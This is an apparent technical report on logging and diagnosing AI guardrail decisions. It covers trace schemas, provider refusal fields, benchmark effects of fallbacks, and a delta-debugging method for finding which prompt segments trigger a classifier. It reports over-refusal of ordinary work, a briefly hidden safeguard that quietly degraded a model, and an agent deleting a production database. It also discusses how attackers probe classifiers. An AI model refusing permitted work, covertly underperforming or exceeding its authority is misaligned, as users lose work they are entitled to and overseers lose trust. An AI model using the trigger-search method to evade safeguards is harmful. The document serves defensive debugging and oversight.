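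*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that logs an agent's own steps. The package wraps the methods (named operations) in the agent's code and writes one record when a call starts and another when it finishes or fails. These records make up the operational part of the log. A cognitive part covers exchanges with the model, including any reasoning the model returns, and a contextual part covers files, databases and web services. Every record has an ID, a time, a trace ID and a span ID.

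In the login-bug run, AgentTrace's contextual records would show the search that brought in the report, along with its provenance, which Model Armor's spans lack. But AgentTrace has no dedicated fields for a guardrail's decision, and it may not preserve the exact text. AlSayyad and colleagues say that the system captures raw prompts, but in their schema the operational records hold summaries of results and the cognitive records hold excerpts. An investigator who reruns a classifier on a summary can't expect to get the original score.

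AgentTrace never lets a logging failure stop the agent. This is sensible for a tool that developers are meant to leave on, but a run can finish with gaps in its record. The shared fields that AlSayyad and colleagues list don't include a parent ID, so someone with only the local log file may have to infer the tree of events from their times and order. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no measurements, and they don't test whether an investigator could explain a failure from the logs.

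If Model Armor's spans and AgentTrace's records shared a trace ID, a developer could connect the decision to the steps that led to it, but would still need to save the scored text separately.

### The reconstructability pilot

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a May 2026 pilot that tested how much of a decision an investigator could recover from the traces of six toolkits. Solozobov ran his own software, the Decision Trace Reconstructor, on one example trace per toolkit. It checked each trace for seven properties and graded each property as full, partial, missing or opaque. A property was missing if the trace had no evidence of the required type, and opaque if it existed in principle but nobody outside the system could inspect it.

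The properties were the inputs, the policy that governed the decision, the person or system the agent acted for, what the agent was allowed to do, its reasoning, its action, and the state afterwards. A full grade scores one, a partial grade scores half, and any other grade scores zero.

| Property | Amazon Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry (Google Vertex) | Model Context Protocol |
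|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy | Full | Full | Missing | Full | Missing | Missing |
| Operator's identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing |
| Limits of authority | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing | Full |
| Reasoning | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
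| State afterwards | Full | Missing | Full | Full | Missing | Partial |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

All six traces showed what the agent did, but only three showed which policy applied. Part of the difference comes from how the toolkits record events. OpenAI's toolkit has a dedicated span for guardrails, and Amazon's has a trace type for them. Anthropic's tool calls appear inside ordinary messages, so an investigator has to work through the conversation. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, produces evidence message by message, so an investigator has to piece the steps together.

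The scores aren't a ranking of the companies, and Solozobov doesn't present them as one. The traces were hand-made examples with placeholder data, from the same project as his software, and he alone classified the results. The Bedrock example got full marks for policy because it includes a guardrail step that names a policy, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, its policy grade would have been "missing". A company that adds its own attributes to OpenTelemetry's spans could also score above 42.9%. Solozobov plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per toolkit.

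The pilot gives a reason to check what a trace contains before relying on it. All six toolkits produce traces, but a reviewer could not have determined from the trace in the Anthropic or Vertex example which policy governed the action. Solozobov found a similar gap in the public record of a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. The record showed the action but not the policy or the limits of the agent's authority.

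Even a perfect score would leave gaps for guardrails, because none of the seven properties covers the threshold or the boundaries between segments. A full grade for inputs requires complete evidence of what went in, but not a label showing who wrote each passage.

### A sample guardrail record

A guardrail record should therefore contain more than the current conventions specify. The invented record below is for span 8, where the guardrail scored the task description and the proposed command together.

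| Field | Sample value | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID and parent span | Trace 7c1e…, span 7 | Which run and which tool call the guardrail stopped |
| Hash of the scored text | SHA-256: 9f42… | Whether a saved copy is exactly the text that the guardrail scored |
| Location of the scored text | Secure store, item 5518 | Where to get the text for a rerun |
| Segments and origins | Tokens 1–120: task description, main model, span 4. Tokens 121–160: command, subagent's model, span 6 | What to remove in a test, and who or what wrote it |
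| Guardrail and version | command-check 3.2 | Which classifier to run again |
| Policy version | 14 September 2026 | Whether the policy at the time allowed the command |
| Score | 0.62 | How much the score changes when a segment is missing |
| Threshold | 0.50 | How close the decision was |
| Action taken | Denied; the command did not run | What the guardrail did about the score |

The segment list shows that the first segment came from span 4, so the investigator next looks up what the main model had received when it wrote the task description. If the developer also records segments for model calls, the list for that call includes the search results, the search tool and the name of the report's file. This shows that the main model had received the report, but the investigator would need to test the model to find out whether the report led it to ask for the password test.

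A text's hash is a fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one character of the text changes. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system, which adds these hashes to OpenTelemetry traces. They present this as a way to give regulators evidence without invading privacy. But nobody can recover the text from its hash or run a classifier on the hash, so attribution also needs the stored text and is possible only while that text is kept.

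Storing every request in full can take a lot of space. If an agent makes 300 calls with about 16,000 tokens in each request, the total is about 4.8 million tokens, or very roughly 20 megabytes of plain English text. Most of this text is repeated, so a developer can save each segment once, under its hash, and list the hashes in order in each record. The record must also include any separators or labels that the software placed between segments, since the classifier scored those too.

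The text a guardrail scores may be quite different from the agent's own request. In Codex, a second agent can review actions that need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads a compact transcript and the main agent's exact proposed action. The transcript typically includes user messages, relevant tool calls and tool outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer occasionally looks up missing context too. To rerun the review on the same text, a developer would need a log of the transcript, the proposed action and anything the reviewer looked up.

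The action field should distinguish a denial from a failure. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, explains that Codex also blocks an action if the review times out, in which case there may be no trigger to find. A completed review returns a risk score, a risk level and a written rationale. The rationale is worth saving as a clue, but it is a language model's explanation and doesn't replace a test with the suspected text removed.

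The log for a guardrail with several stages, such as Anthropic's production system, needs to include the score and threshold for each stage. With only the final score, a reader would be unable to tell which stage triggered the guardrail.

The log must include requests that passed the guardrail as well as those that triggered it. In the first login-bug example, comparing the blocked request with earlier ones pointed to the search results, which would have been impossible if only the blocked request had been logged. Recording the scores of passing requests is also useful, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.48 between two of them may identify a segment that added most of the score before another pushed the total over 0.50.

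All this assumes the developer runs the guardrail. If a model provider runs it, the developer can save the request but can record only the details of the decision that the provider returns.

### Why versions belong in the record

A July 2026 update to Codex reportedly made its reviewer block ordinary work. Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0 changed the reviewer's instructions, and that the reviewer then mistook normal git pushes to private repositories for attempts to steal data. A git push sends a programmer's saved changes to another copy of the project, usually on a server. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms that the version came out on 9 July. On 13 July OpenAI released version 0.144.2, which, according to the release note Vaughan quotes, restored the previous review policy, request format and tool behaviour after a "prompting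 regression". The quoted sentence doesn't mention git, so the claim about git pushes comes from Vaughan alone.

Suppose a developer investigates one of these blocks a week later using the repaired version, and the same push goes through. Without a version in the log, the developer might conclude that the guardrail behaves randomly, or that a file in the repository caused the block and has since changed. Deleting segments one at a time wouldn't help, because the repaired reviewer passes even the complete text. Logging the version would let the developer sort the blocked pushes by release and see that they all came from 0.144.0.

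Dates are a poor substitute for recording the release, because programmers install updates at different times. On 12 July some were probably still using an older release, and on 14 July others may not yet have installed the fix.

The release number alone isn't enough either. OpenAI lets companies and individual users customise the review policy, so two people with the same release can have different rules. The three things OpenAI restored also belong in different parts of the record. The policy version covers a change to the rules. A change to the request format would show up in the saved text if the developer saved what the reviewer received. The software version covers a change in how the tools behave, which might alter the proposed action before the reviewer reads it.

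## What do model providers disclose when their own classifiers fire?

Providers' disclosures about their own classifiers range from no sign that a guardrail fired to the exact words that matched a rule.

### Five levels of disclosure

The table applies five levels of disclosure to the login-bug session, where lines from the penetration-test report were the likely trigger.

| Level | What the programmer would get | What remains unknown |
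|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An ordinary answer, perhaps a worse one | Whether a guardrail acted at all |
| Verdict | A notice that the model refused or that another model answered | The reason and the text responsible |
| Category | "Cybersecurity" | Which of the eleven segments to inspect |
| Segment | "The text search results" | Which of the 600 tokens mattered |
| Matched words | The lines from the report | Whether those lines would have been enough alone |

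Even the last two levels can mislead if the provider names only one of two inputs that trigger the classifier in combination, or only one of two copies that would each trigger it alone. A complete answer would list every minimal set of inputs sufficient to trigger the classifier.

Scores are hard to place on this scale because a provider could return a category and a score without identifying which segment triggered the classifier, though the score would make deletion tests more informative.

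### Where the main interfaces stand

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI moderation service describe the interfaces as they were in 2025. The Anthropic entry is for November 2026.

| Interface | What it returns | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusals | A policy area, or an empty value | Category, sometimes only a verdict |
| OpenAI's moderation service | A yes or no and a score for each category | Category, with scores |
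| Azure's content filters | A category and severity, separately for the prompt and the answer | Category |
| Azure's Prompt Shields | A yes or no for the user's prompt and for each document | Segment |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: content filters and banned topics | The category or topic, with a confidence level for content filters | Category |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: word lists and personal data | The text that matched | Matched words |

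OpenAI's moderation service is a separate check that developers run on text they choose. They can submit segments one at a time and compare the scores, but those scores come from the moderation classifier and may be of little use in explaining why a different guardrail blocked the agent. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks on its coding models are one such guardrail. After the company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it could reroute a request that looked like risky security work to the older GPT-5.2. A developer who knows the reason for the switch knows the category the request was flagged under, but not which passage triggered the check.

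Prompt Shields looks for attempts to take control of a model, including instructions hidden in a document. It reports on each document separately, so a developer whose agent has read five web pages can learn which page triggered it. But if the application joins the pages into one document, they share one result. And if Prompt Shields scores each document by itself, its results resemble those of the single-segment test, so two pages that form an attack only when combined could both pass.

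A Bedrock word list or email address pattern fires on a particular string, so Amazon can easily return that string to a developer who has turned on detailed results. Bedrock's content filters, like Anthropic's classifiers, are trained on examples and have no single matched string to return. To identify the passage that triggered one of these classifiers, a provider would have to run an attribution method on top of it and vouch for the result.

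### Anthropic's refusal response, field by field

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what developers receive through the company's API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. A refusal comes back with the web's standard success code, 200, so software that checks only for error codes will miss it.

| Field | Possible values | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
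| stop_reason | "refusal" | The model's response ended in a refusal |
| category | One of five policy areas, or null | Which kind of harm the classifier detected |
| explanation | A sentence, or null | The category in ordinary words |
| recommended_model | A model's name, or null | Which model to try if the automatic fallback couldn't run |
| content | Empty, or part of an answer | Whether the answer had begun |
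| usage.iterations | An entry for each attempt | Which models ran, and how many tokens each read and wrote |

An object called stop_details contains the category, explanation and recommended model. Four of the five categories cover cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The fifth, general_harms, covers other parts of Anthropic's usage policy. For every category except reasoning extraction, Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger it.

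The explanation adds little information. Anthropic's example reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, gives a longer sentence for the same category, but neither sentence points to any text in the request. Anthropic says the wording isn't stable and advises developers to display it rather than write software that depends on it, so an investigator who wants to count similar refusals should group them by category.

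The category and explanation are both null, meaning empty, when a refusal doesn't fit a named category. Anthropic describes this as a normal, permanent value. Bricken and colleagues explain that the main model can also decline a request on its own judgement, and that this refusal has the same stop_reason as a classifier's block. Only the category distinguishes the two, so a null value can leave the investigator unsure whether a classifier fired at all.

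The timing of a refusal is a better clue. A refusal can come before any output or partway through the answer, and with an exchange classifier, the investigator needs to examine the answer only if it had already begun. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial answers, which is sensible for the product, but a developer who wants to trace the decision should save a copy in the log first.

Developers can ask Anthropic to retry refused requests on another model automatically, but this can make it hard to tell when the first model was stopped. If it was stopped partway through and the application receives the answer all at once instead of as a stream, Anthropic leaves the unfinished text out of the response, so the refusal looks as if it came before any output.

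The record in `usage.iterations` shows whether the classifier stopped the model before or after it began to answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 has an entry with 535 input tokens and no output tokens, followed by an entry for Opus 4.8 with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. The classifier therefore stopped Fable 5 before it wrote anything. If the first entry had shown 180 output tokens, Fable 5 would have begun an answer, though its text would be missing. The usual token totals elsewhere in the response cover only the model that answered, so a developer who logs only those totals will have no record of the first attempt.

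A fallback also leaves a marker in the answer where one model took over from another. (After one fallback, Anthropic may send later turns straight to the second model, and those turns have no marker.) According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the marker named only the two models. Since stop_details is null when the second model succeeds, a developer who turned on automatic fallback received an answer but not the category. By November, Anthropic had added the category to the marker in a field called "trigger". That name could mislead someone tracing a decision, because the field holds a policy area and not the text that made the classifier fire.

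No field in either version identifies the passage, or even the segment, that triggered the classifier. Anthropic does give general advice about the reasoning extraction category. It says the usual cause is a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning, and that the wording may be in a system prompt, a skill or a tool description. This directs developers to the preamble, where few would look first. If rewording doesn't help, Anthropic suggests contacting support with the request's ID.

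An agent can produce several refusals in a single turn because its subagents send their own requests. Automatic fallback doesn't extend to model calls made inside a tool, so the main agent may continue on another model while a subagent's request fails. The developer needs to save the refusal fields for every call, along with the span it came from.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and said it would tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. The system card, a 319-page report on the model's safety and abilities, described another safeguard that worked differently.

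Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. For requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Anthropic would limit how effective Fable 5 was. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over. Anthropic named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
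- Steering vectors change the model's activations while it runs.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights that alter how the model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders couldn't check this estimate because the people affected had no way to know that they were.

This is the bottom level of the scale for a trace, because the developer's log would show the request as sent, an ordinary answer, and Fable 5's name. A poor answer could have come from a hard task, a vague prompt or the safeguard. If the safeguard used steering or fine-tuning, even an exact copy of the text the model read would have shown nothing unusual. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model.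 Anthropic raises this as a possible welfare problem and says that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. An investigator could also easily have mistaken the safeguard's effects for an ordinary fault.

Criticism began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Understanding AI reported that critics feared academics would be unable to benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned".

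Anthropic reversed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June. Requests flagged for frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason. The company revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog. The revised section on safeguards no longer gives the 0.03% estimate.

Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Making the fallback visible doesn't address that complaint. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong forum review of the system card, accepted Anthropic's reasons for keeping others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, but treated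 the hidden safeguard as a serious mistake that the company had fixed within 48 hours.

### Would naming the passage help attackers?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for keeping its safeguard hidden. The company argues that people can probe a visible safeguard by sending variations of a request and learning from each refusal what gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could ship it quickly with few false alarms. The company then called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place, and why.

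Anthropic told Goldman that, with the reversal, users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If the argument about narrowness is right, some people with harmless requests now get a weaker model because the safeguard has to withstand probing. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of false positives before and after the change, so the size of any increase is unknown.

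The argument about probing is stronger against naming the passage that triggered the classifier. An attacker learns from a refusal that something in the request was unacceptable. If they also saw the matched words, they would know what to rewrite and need fewer attempts to find wording that passes. The critics' argument gives little direct support for naming passages. They objected that nobody could trust a result without knowing whether Anthropic had weakened the model, and a verdict on every request is enough to settle that. Naming passages would instead help developers fix the problem, since a developer who knows only that a cybersecurity classifier fired still can't tell whether to edit the project instructions, a memory file or a search result.

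But attackers and developers don't gain equally from every level of disclosure. Someone who types a harmful request into a chat window already knows where the harmful text is, so they gain nothing from learning that the trigger was in "the user's message". An agent's developer may not know which of fifty tool results to inspect, and the segment's name would save most of that work. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually doesn't see the refusal, whereas the developer does. The main risk is an attacker who spreads harmful material over several files to find out which ones trigger the classifier.

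Naming the segment is therefore a more reasonable compromise than naming the words. Prompt Shields already does something similar, though for a narrower kind of harm. A provider could also share the detail only with organisations it has vetted, or provide it through support. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to help it identify false positives, so during that time it should have the text needed to work out what triggered a classifier.

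Charging for refusals is another way to discourage probing. In June, Anthropic did not charge for a refusal that came before any output. It now does if the category is biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction, and says this is meant to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale. It chose those categories because it measures few false positives in them. Such refusals are still free for cybersecurity and general harms, which suggests that Anthropic is less confident that false positives are rare there.

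The charge is small for an honest investigation. Resending the login-bug request eleven times, leaving out a different one of its eleven segments each time, would use about 161,000 input tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that is about $1.61, plus the price of any answers. Sending the full request ten thousand times would cost about $1,600. The charge makes mass probing more expensive without hiding anything from the developer, though it would hardly stop a well-funded attacker.

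### What refusals do to benchmark scores

Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions as a fallback for Fable 5, so evaluators had to decide what Fable 5's score meant. They could do this only because the fallbacks were visible. If the limit had been hidden, they would have had a single score and no way to tell which answers it affected.

The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. The institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer by default. The refusal then typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure at the task. Evaluators can instead configure Inspect to stop with an error when a refusal occurs, or to use Anthropic's automatic fallback.

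When a fallback model answers, Inspect records the model that the evaluator requested, the model that answered, and the number of requests affected. It also keeps Anthropic's `usage.iterations` record and counts the fallbacks for each test item, including those in subagents, so an evaluator can find every item that Opus 4.8 helped with and score those separately. However, Inspect changes Anthropic's `stop_reason` of "refusal" to "content_filter", so someone who searches both sets of logs for the same value will miss the refusals in one set.

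UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the API reports the refusal category, the reason the first model declined, when a fallback model answers. UK AISI's Inspect page says it doesn't, but Anthropic's current page says the category is in the marker's "trigger" field. The Inspect page already covers Anthropic's newer billing rules, so it hasn't simply gone without updates since June. A developer should check a real response for the field before relying on either account.

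How often Fable 5 fell back depended heavily on the material. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models on a set of ten tests, recorded them in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. In Anthropic's own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Sessions, tasks and trials are different units, so these rates don't show that one tester found the classifier stricter than another.

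The same runs give an idea of how much the safeguards lower Fable 5's score. Anthropic reports 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallbacks and 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. The older Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, so on this test the fallbacks removed more than two-thirds of Fable 5's potential lead over it. Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work.

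How a benchmark scores refusals can matter a lot. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports the results when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures instead.

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
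|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a combined score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

On GPQA, Fable 5 scored 55.56% without a fallback and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that were refused and that Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 may have been able to answer them too, so 55.56% is a better measure of what a developer gets without a fallback than of what the model can do. The combined index barely changes, so someone who saw only the index would miss this gap.

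Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that involved Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. If Opus 4.8 had been involved in 35% of the tasks, the combined figure would be about 21%, so the published rates probably don't all cover the same tasks or use the same weighting. When both models worked on a task, evaluators also can't credit the result to one of them without checking which steps each performed. Claude Code recorded the switch between models in a separate log event, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs for it.

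Fable 5's successor had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench tasks were fallback-assisted, and that counting them as failures lowered the model's score from 85.02% to 79.03%. That drop corresponds to 16 tasks, so the other seven had evidently failed even with the fallback.

These comparisons show how much refusals changed a score, but not which text caused them. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that refusal rates depended heavily on the program running the model. On one biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. For Opus 5, the refusal rate was mostly higher in Claude Code. The two programs probably send different preambles and may also lead the model to read different files or take different steps.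 Any of these could explain the gap, and a developer can't tell which one does from a category in the response.

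## How can a developer find the trigger when nobody names it?

A developer who knows only the category of a refusal can look for the trigger by changing the request, sending it again and checking whether the guardrail still fires. In two false alarms from the summer of 2026, the users found plausible explanations, but the published accounts include no experiments confirming them.

### A session that contained only "hello!"

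On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue 66657 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes his report that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session he opened, even when he typed only "hello!". He added that the request contained no project content, tool calls or file reads when the classifier fired.

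The fallback happened whatever he typed, which is good evidence that the typed message wasn't the trigger. The cause was probably something the sessions had in common, such as the preamble, his account or the classifier's settings.

Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, reports in its blog post *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) that Famulare blamed the preamble. He concluded that the classifier was scoring Claude Code's system prompt, the tool descriptions and the names of the tool servers he had connected. One server was named IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections, which a biology classifier could associate with epidemiology. Hyrax also reports that the classifier fired on a bare "hello" in six sessions in a row. The passage Claburn quotes mentions one such session and no server names.

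Claude Code's core instructions probably did not trigger the classifier by themselves. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned write-up of a test conducted through Claude Code, reports that Fable 5 answered all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. If the classifier was the same in both cases, something specific to Famulare's set-up or account helped trigger it.

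The server names fit that description, but so does everything else specific to him. Four tests, each with "hello!" as the only typed message, would narrow down the trigger.

| Set-up | If the guardrail fires | If it doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as before | The false alarm is repeatable | Something has changed since the report |
| All customisations off | They aren't needed, so the cause is elsewhere | At least one customisation is needed |
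| Everything except the disease-burden server | That server isn't needed, though another may have the same effect | That server is needed in this set-up |
| The disease-burden server as the only customisation | The server is enough when added to the core instructions | It needs something else from the set-up |

Neither Claburn nor Hyrax mentions Famulare disconnecting the server and trying again. His diagnosis is therefore still a suspicion, well supported for the preamble and weaker for the server's name.

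Neither account reports that Anthropic confirmed the diagnosis. A spokesperson told The Register, which published Claburn's article, that the company had made its safeguards too stringent and was working to reduce false positives for biological research. This general admission doesn't identify what triggered the classifier in Famulare's sessions.

Anthropic's *Model configuration* supports the idea that a preamble can be the trigger. It warns that a fallback can happen on the first request of a session, before the user sends anything unusual, because that request includes project instructions and git status (a summary of recent changes to the project's files). Anthropic suggests starting Claude Code with the option `--safe-mode`, which turns off project instructions, skills, tool servers and hooks but leaves git status and folder names in the request. If the guardrail still fires, the developer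 can try again from a new, empty folder.

### A skill that stopped working

Mike Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, described another false alarm in August 2026. He used a Claude Code skill, a file of reusable instructions, to read roughly a dozen technology sites and produce a digest of the previous day's articles. After a couple of months of daily use, it stopped with a message that Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged the request and that they could sometimes flag legitimate cybersecurity work.

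Loukides pasted the message into another Claude Code session and asked what was happening. The model attributed it to the skill's descriptions of three sites, particularly the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the description of Hacker News. Claude had written that description, which Loukides considered wrong. The model offered to substitute more neutral wording, such as "security industry news", but Loukides edited the file himself.

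The original session still returned the same error whatever he typed, and it even failed to save the edited skill to his GitHub repository. In a new session, Sonnet ran the skill correctly. These results fill three of the four cells in a comparison.

| | Original session | New Sonnet session |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | Blocked | Not reported |
| Edited description | Blocked, with the original text still in the history | Worked |

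Loukides edited the skill's description and started a new session at the same time, so the new session might have worked without the edit. The skill also fetches fresh articles each time it runs, so the first session might have read one that described an exploit in detail, and the new session might have read a different set. A fair test would run the original and edited skills in separate new sessions, using saved copies of the same articles.

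The skill's history is another reason for doubt. If the description had been in the file for those two months, it had not been enough to trigger the guardrail before. Either the guardrail or the model had changed, or the articles had added something new. Loukides thought the cause was a change outside his control, which is plausible, but he doesn't report a test that distinguishes between these explanations.

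He also ran the unedited skill successfully with Haiku, and a very similar one with GPT 5.6. Those runs do little to identify which words triggered the guardrail on Sonnet 5, because other models may have different guardrails.

### Asking the model for an explanation

The model that Loukides consulted had the error message and could suggest which parts of the skill looked suspicious. But it ran in a different session from the one the guardrail blocked, and he doesn't mention giving it a score or a record of the classifier's decision. Its answer was therefore an informed guess.

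Such a guess can save time by suggesting what to test first. It can also mislead, because a model tends to pick the passage that looks most dangerous to a reader, while a classifier may respond to something less obvious. A developer can guard against this by testing both the passage the model named and one it didn't. If replacing either passage on its own stops the guardrail from firing, the model's explanation was incomplete.

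When Loukides asked why the original session stayed blocked, the model answered that the safeguards judge the whole conversation, which matches Anthropic's description of its checks. A model can repeat what its maker has documented, but the documentation doesn't cover which phrase in Loukides's file pushed the score over the threshold.

### Triggers that stay in the history

Editing a file on disk doesn't change the copy already in an agent's history. When Claude Code loaded the skill, it added the skill's text to the history that accompanies every later message. Loukides's request to save his work therefore arrived with the original description and anything else in the history that could have triggered the guardrail.

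Starting a new session removes the old text but also loses the useful context, which Loukides thought too high a penalty for a harmless project. A developer who assembles requests in their own code can keep more of that context by resuming from the last request that passed, or by deleting only the suspect segment from the saved history.

The same problem can make a diagnosis unreliable. A developer who edits a suspect file and retries in the same session sends both versions. If the guardrail fires again, the developer can't tell from the retry whether the edited version is safe.

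### Replaying the request

To search systematically, the developer saves a copy of the flagged request and works on it outside the live session. This is suitable only for the developer's own material, where the provider's policy allows the work. If the search leads to something the policy restricts, the guardrail worked as intended. The developer can then remove that material if the task doesn't need it, or apply to one of Anthropic's access programmes for verified security and life-science work. Correcting a false description, as Loukides did, is different from disguising an accurate one.

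The developer first sends the request unchanged to check that the guardrail still fires. They then send a control, with every suspect segment replaced by harmless filler. If the guardrail also fires on the control, the cause lies outside those segments. If it fires only on the original request, the developer can replace half of the segments, see whether the guardrail still fires, and continue with the half that contains the trigger.

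Some edited requests will be invalid. For example, Anthropic's interface can reject a conversation if someone deletes the marker that shows where one model took over from another. The guardrail never evaluated the rejected request, so the developer should record it as unresolved and try a different cut.

### Delta debugging on 64 segments

Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, both computer scientists, developed delta debugging to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part responsible. The method also works for guardrails if "crashes" becomes "fires". It repeats the following steps:

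1. Split the current segments into two equal parts and test each part by itself. If one fires, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. If neither fires, split the segments into smaller parts. Test each part by itself, then test what remains when each part is missing. If any of these versions fires, continue with that version.
3. Stop when the parts are single segments and removing any one of them stops the guardrail from firing.

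Suppose a request has 64 segments and segment 23 is the only trigger. The search takes nine runs.

| Run | Segments kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | Fires |
| 2 | 1–16 | Passes |
| 3 | 17–32 | Fires |
| 4 | 17–24 | Fires |
| 5 | 17–20 | Passes |
| 6 | 21–24 | Fires |
| 7 | 21–22 | Passes |
| 8 | 23–24 | Fires |
| 9 | 23 | Fires |

The search takes six to twelve runs, depending on the trigger's position, compared with 64 for deleting each segment in turn. Run 3 is needed because the developer doesn't yet know whether there is only one trigger. If there is, it should be in the other half, since segments 1–16 have just passed.

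Now suppose the guardrail fires only when segments 10 and 50 are both present. Segments 1–32 pass, and so do segments 33–64, because each half contains only one of the pair. A developer who expected a single trigger might give up and conclude that the guardrail fires at random.

Delta debugging next tests quarters, and each quarter passes by itself. Removing segments 1–16 also makes the request pass, because segment 10 is gone. Removing segments 17–32 leaves both 10 and 50, so the guardrail fires and the search can discard the removed segments. It can then discard 33–48 for the same reason. The same process narrows the remaining 32 segments, 1–16 and 49–64, to just 10 and 50. This takes 38 runs if the developer reuses the results of combinations already tested.

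The search is shorter but its result is easier to misread if segments 10 and 50 are copies and either one alone triggers the guardrail. Segments 1–32 trigger it, so the method discards the other half and finds segment 10 after eight runs, without ever testing segment 50. The developer therefore has to delete segment 10 from the full request and replay the other 63 segments. If the guardrail fires again, they search those segments too, and repeat the process until the remaining segments pass.

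Each search finds one firing set, which is minimal in the sense that every segment in it is necessary. Other sets may overlap with it. For example, if segment 10 triggers the guardrail when combined with either 50 or 60, the search might return 10 and 50. Deleting both would make the request pass without revealing the combination of 10 and 60. Deleting them one at a time is more informative. The guardrail still fires without 50, so there must be another combination, but the request passes without 10.

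### What can spoil a replay

A replay is informative only if nothing but the edited text differs between the two runs. With a provider's guardrail, several other things can change.

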